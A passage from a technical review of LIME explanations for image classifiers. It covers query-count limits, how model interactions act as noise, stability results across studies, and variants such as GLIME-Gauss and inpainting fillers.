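bits. As the noise vanishes, this number grows without limit, and the lower bound on the number of queries falls to nothing. A linear black box that always returns the same output for the same input is therefore exempt from the information limit, apart from numerical rounding. The counting limits still apply to it.

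Satisfying the bound does not guarantee recovery. Karakaya and Ercetin tested a linear model with 12 features, two of which mattered, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two queries cannot distinguish all 12 features, because two masks produce only four on-off patterns and some features must share one. Yet two queries satisfy the bound, since the formula gives up to 3.8 bits per query and identifying two features out of 12 takes 6.0 bits. Some of the bits from each query describe how large the scores are, which does not help identify the features that matter.

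In that test, an exhaustive search over all 66 pairs of features began to succeed reliably near the number of queries predicted by the information estimate. The lasso needed more queries, and ordinary least squares needed the most. The test uses the lasso to represent LIME, which favors LIME because the package's default ridge fit would do worse when few features matter.

Their experiment with a photograph of an astronaut comes closer to image LIME. The black box sums the brightness of the pixels in the face and adds Gaussian noise, so it is a noisy linear model. With 800 queries, an explanation with about 60 patches highlighted the face, but one with about 10,000 pixels did not. With 300 queries and ridge regression, the explanation's correlation with the true map remained high for patch counts well below 150 and fell towards zero at around 300.

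Karakaya and Ercetin interpret this collapse as a sign that the queries no longer carry enough information for any method to succeed. The counting argument gives a simpler explanation, since a dense regression on 300 queries has fewer equations than unknowns once there are more than 300 patches. If the number of relevant patches stayed at five, 300 bits would be enough to locate them among more than $10^{18}$. In the photograph, though, smaller patches mean that more of them fall on the face, so $k$ rises with $d$ and the message grows much faster than in the table. A second sweep with the lasso supports Karakaya and Ercetin's account better, because the correlation fell sharply where the message exceeded the estimated information.

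They also tested a model with interactions and no noise,

$$f = z^\top\Phi + \alpha\, z^\top Q z,$$

using fewer queries than features. As the interactions grew as strong as the linear part, both the lasso and the ridge regression hit an error floor. For a linear black box, $\alpha = 0$ and this floor disappears. The floor is also not proof that recovery is impossible for a real network. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the misfit as Gaussian noise, which by their own account gives a lower limit on capacity, whereas an impossibility proof requires an upper limit.

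### Interactions behave like noise

In a fit to a deep network, the surrogate's errors play the part of noise, although the network itself is deterministic. Each run draws different masks and so meets different errors. For fair coin flips, equal weights and no penalty, suppose the errors behave like independent noise and all patch scores have the same size. The standard deviation of a score between runs, as a share of its size, is then roughly

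$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}\cdot\frac{d}{n-d-1}},$$

where $R^2$ is the fit that the surrogate would have on fresh samples.

With $R^2 = 0.4$ and 1,000 samples, this comes to 31 per cent for 60 patches and 80 per cent for 300. For a linear black box, $R^2 = 1$ and the variation is zero at any number of patches below the counting limit. Finer patches make the scores for a nonlinear model less reliable mainly because they divide the same total effect into smaller scores, while the errors stay large. The $R^2$ computed on the fitted samples is too high here, because an unpenalised surrogate with 300 patches and 1,000 samples has an $R^2$ of about 0.3 even when it fits pure noise.

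The errors are large because LIME makes large changes to the image. Blacking out half of an image moves it by about 0.7 times its length as a vector of pixels, and Tan and colleagues measured about the same distance on ImageNet. A network may be close to linear for a slight change in brightness but respond very differently when half of the image is missing.

LIME's masked images can look unnatural, which adds to the errors. Agarwal and Nguyen show a photograph that the network labels "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowers the probability to 0.391. In one of LIME's samples, grey patches hide the background but leave the car visible, and the probability falls to 0.003. Many masks then give near-zero outputs regardless of what they hide, so LIME has little variation to fit.

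Removing an object from a picture can also leave information about it behind. A classifier still named the right species in 13.3 per cent of 1,000 bird pictures after the whole bird was replaced with grey, perhaps because the grey area kept the bird's outline. It was right in 26.4 per cent when the bird was blurred, and in 8.9 per cent when the gap was filled with plausible background. Strange pictures don't cause such problems for a linear model, because it applies the same coefficients to every input.

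### How stable and faithful is image LIME on real networks?

The newest results disagree, partly because the studies measured different things. Telnoff and colleagues added a grid of background regions to the text boxes of scanned documents. As they made the grid finer, the rank correlation between runs fell from 0.875 with a single background region to 0.843 with a 4 × 4 grid, 0.763 with 10 × 10, 0.688 with 20 × 10 and 0.615 with 30 × 10. Shrinkage cannot be the cause, because they used no penalty.

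The trend matches what the formula above predicts, though rank correlation may exaggerate it. Most of the extra regions are background, and if their scores are close to zero, noise will reorder them without changing which regions the user sees highlighted.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a much higher figure for ordinary LIME. For each of 100 images, it compares ten explanations that use the same patches but different samples. Kendall's $W$, which measures their agreement, was 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings and ten random rankings would average 0.1. However, the measure covers only the ten patches with the largest average scores, which are the easiest to rank consistently. Together with the falling correlations on documents, this suggests that repeated runs agree well about the highest-scoring patches and poorly about the rest.

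Stable explanations can still be unfaithful. The surrogate for the text boxes, for example, fitted the document network only moderately well. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studies networks that predict how authentic people find an image. It treats a LIME map as meaningful only if the surrogate approximates the network, so it measures the fit separately for each image and interprets each map accordingly. This helps users identify which maps to distrust, though it doesn't improve a poor surrogate.

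That study also uses 1,200 samples and keeps each patch with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. Removing fewer patches keeps the perturbed images closer to the original, which should help when the network is only locally linear. The target for a linear black box stays the same.

### Remedies and their results

Using fewer patches reduces the number of unknowns and the noise in each score, but makes the explanation coarser. Taking more samples reduces the noise but does not remove the interactions or the unnatural images. According to Knab and colleagues, fixes for one of LIME's problems often affect another, and making LIME more local can make it less efficient.

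Some variants change how LIME draws or weights its samples. S-LIME uses a hypothesis test to decide how many samples to draw, and Tan and colleagues describe it as stable but much slower. DLIME replaces random samples with a cluster of training examples, so repeated runs give the same explanation, but its surrogate may approximate the network poorly. ALIME measures distance with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses images. ALIME's overlap between runs was 0.803 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 1,024 samples.

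GLIME-Gauss, another of Tan and colleagues' methods, adds random noise around the image instead of removing patches, so it needs no replacement image. LIME does need one, and its top patch often changed when they switched between six replacements, with an overlap below 0.7 even after 2,000 samples. For GLIME-Gauss, the overlap between runs was 0.911 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 1,024 samples, and it stayed near that level at every bandwidth they tried. But GLIME-Gauss describes the response to small disturbances, so it doesn't show what happens when an object disappears.

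People also preferred GLIME's explanations. Ten participants rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition, and gave GLIME 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96. Another ten rated how much explanations of wrong predictions helped them understand the error, and gave GLIME 3.42 and LIME 2.33. If LIME's weights had collapsed there as they did in the stability tests, the package's default settings might have narrowed the gap. An explanation can also match people's intuition without describing the network correctly.

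The evidence on realistic fillers has become less favourable. In Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments, the inpainter's advantage in stability roughly tripled when they went from 50 patches to 150. It helped most with scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while filling patches with grey gave more stable results for most birds and medium-sized objects. In *Inpainting Insights*, ordinary LIME was the most stable overall, scoring 0.889 for agreement between runs, compared with 0.723 for Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainting method and 0.852 for LILI, a newer photorealistic one. More realistic images may still make the explanations more faithful.
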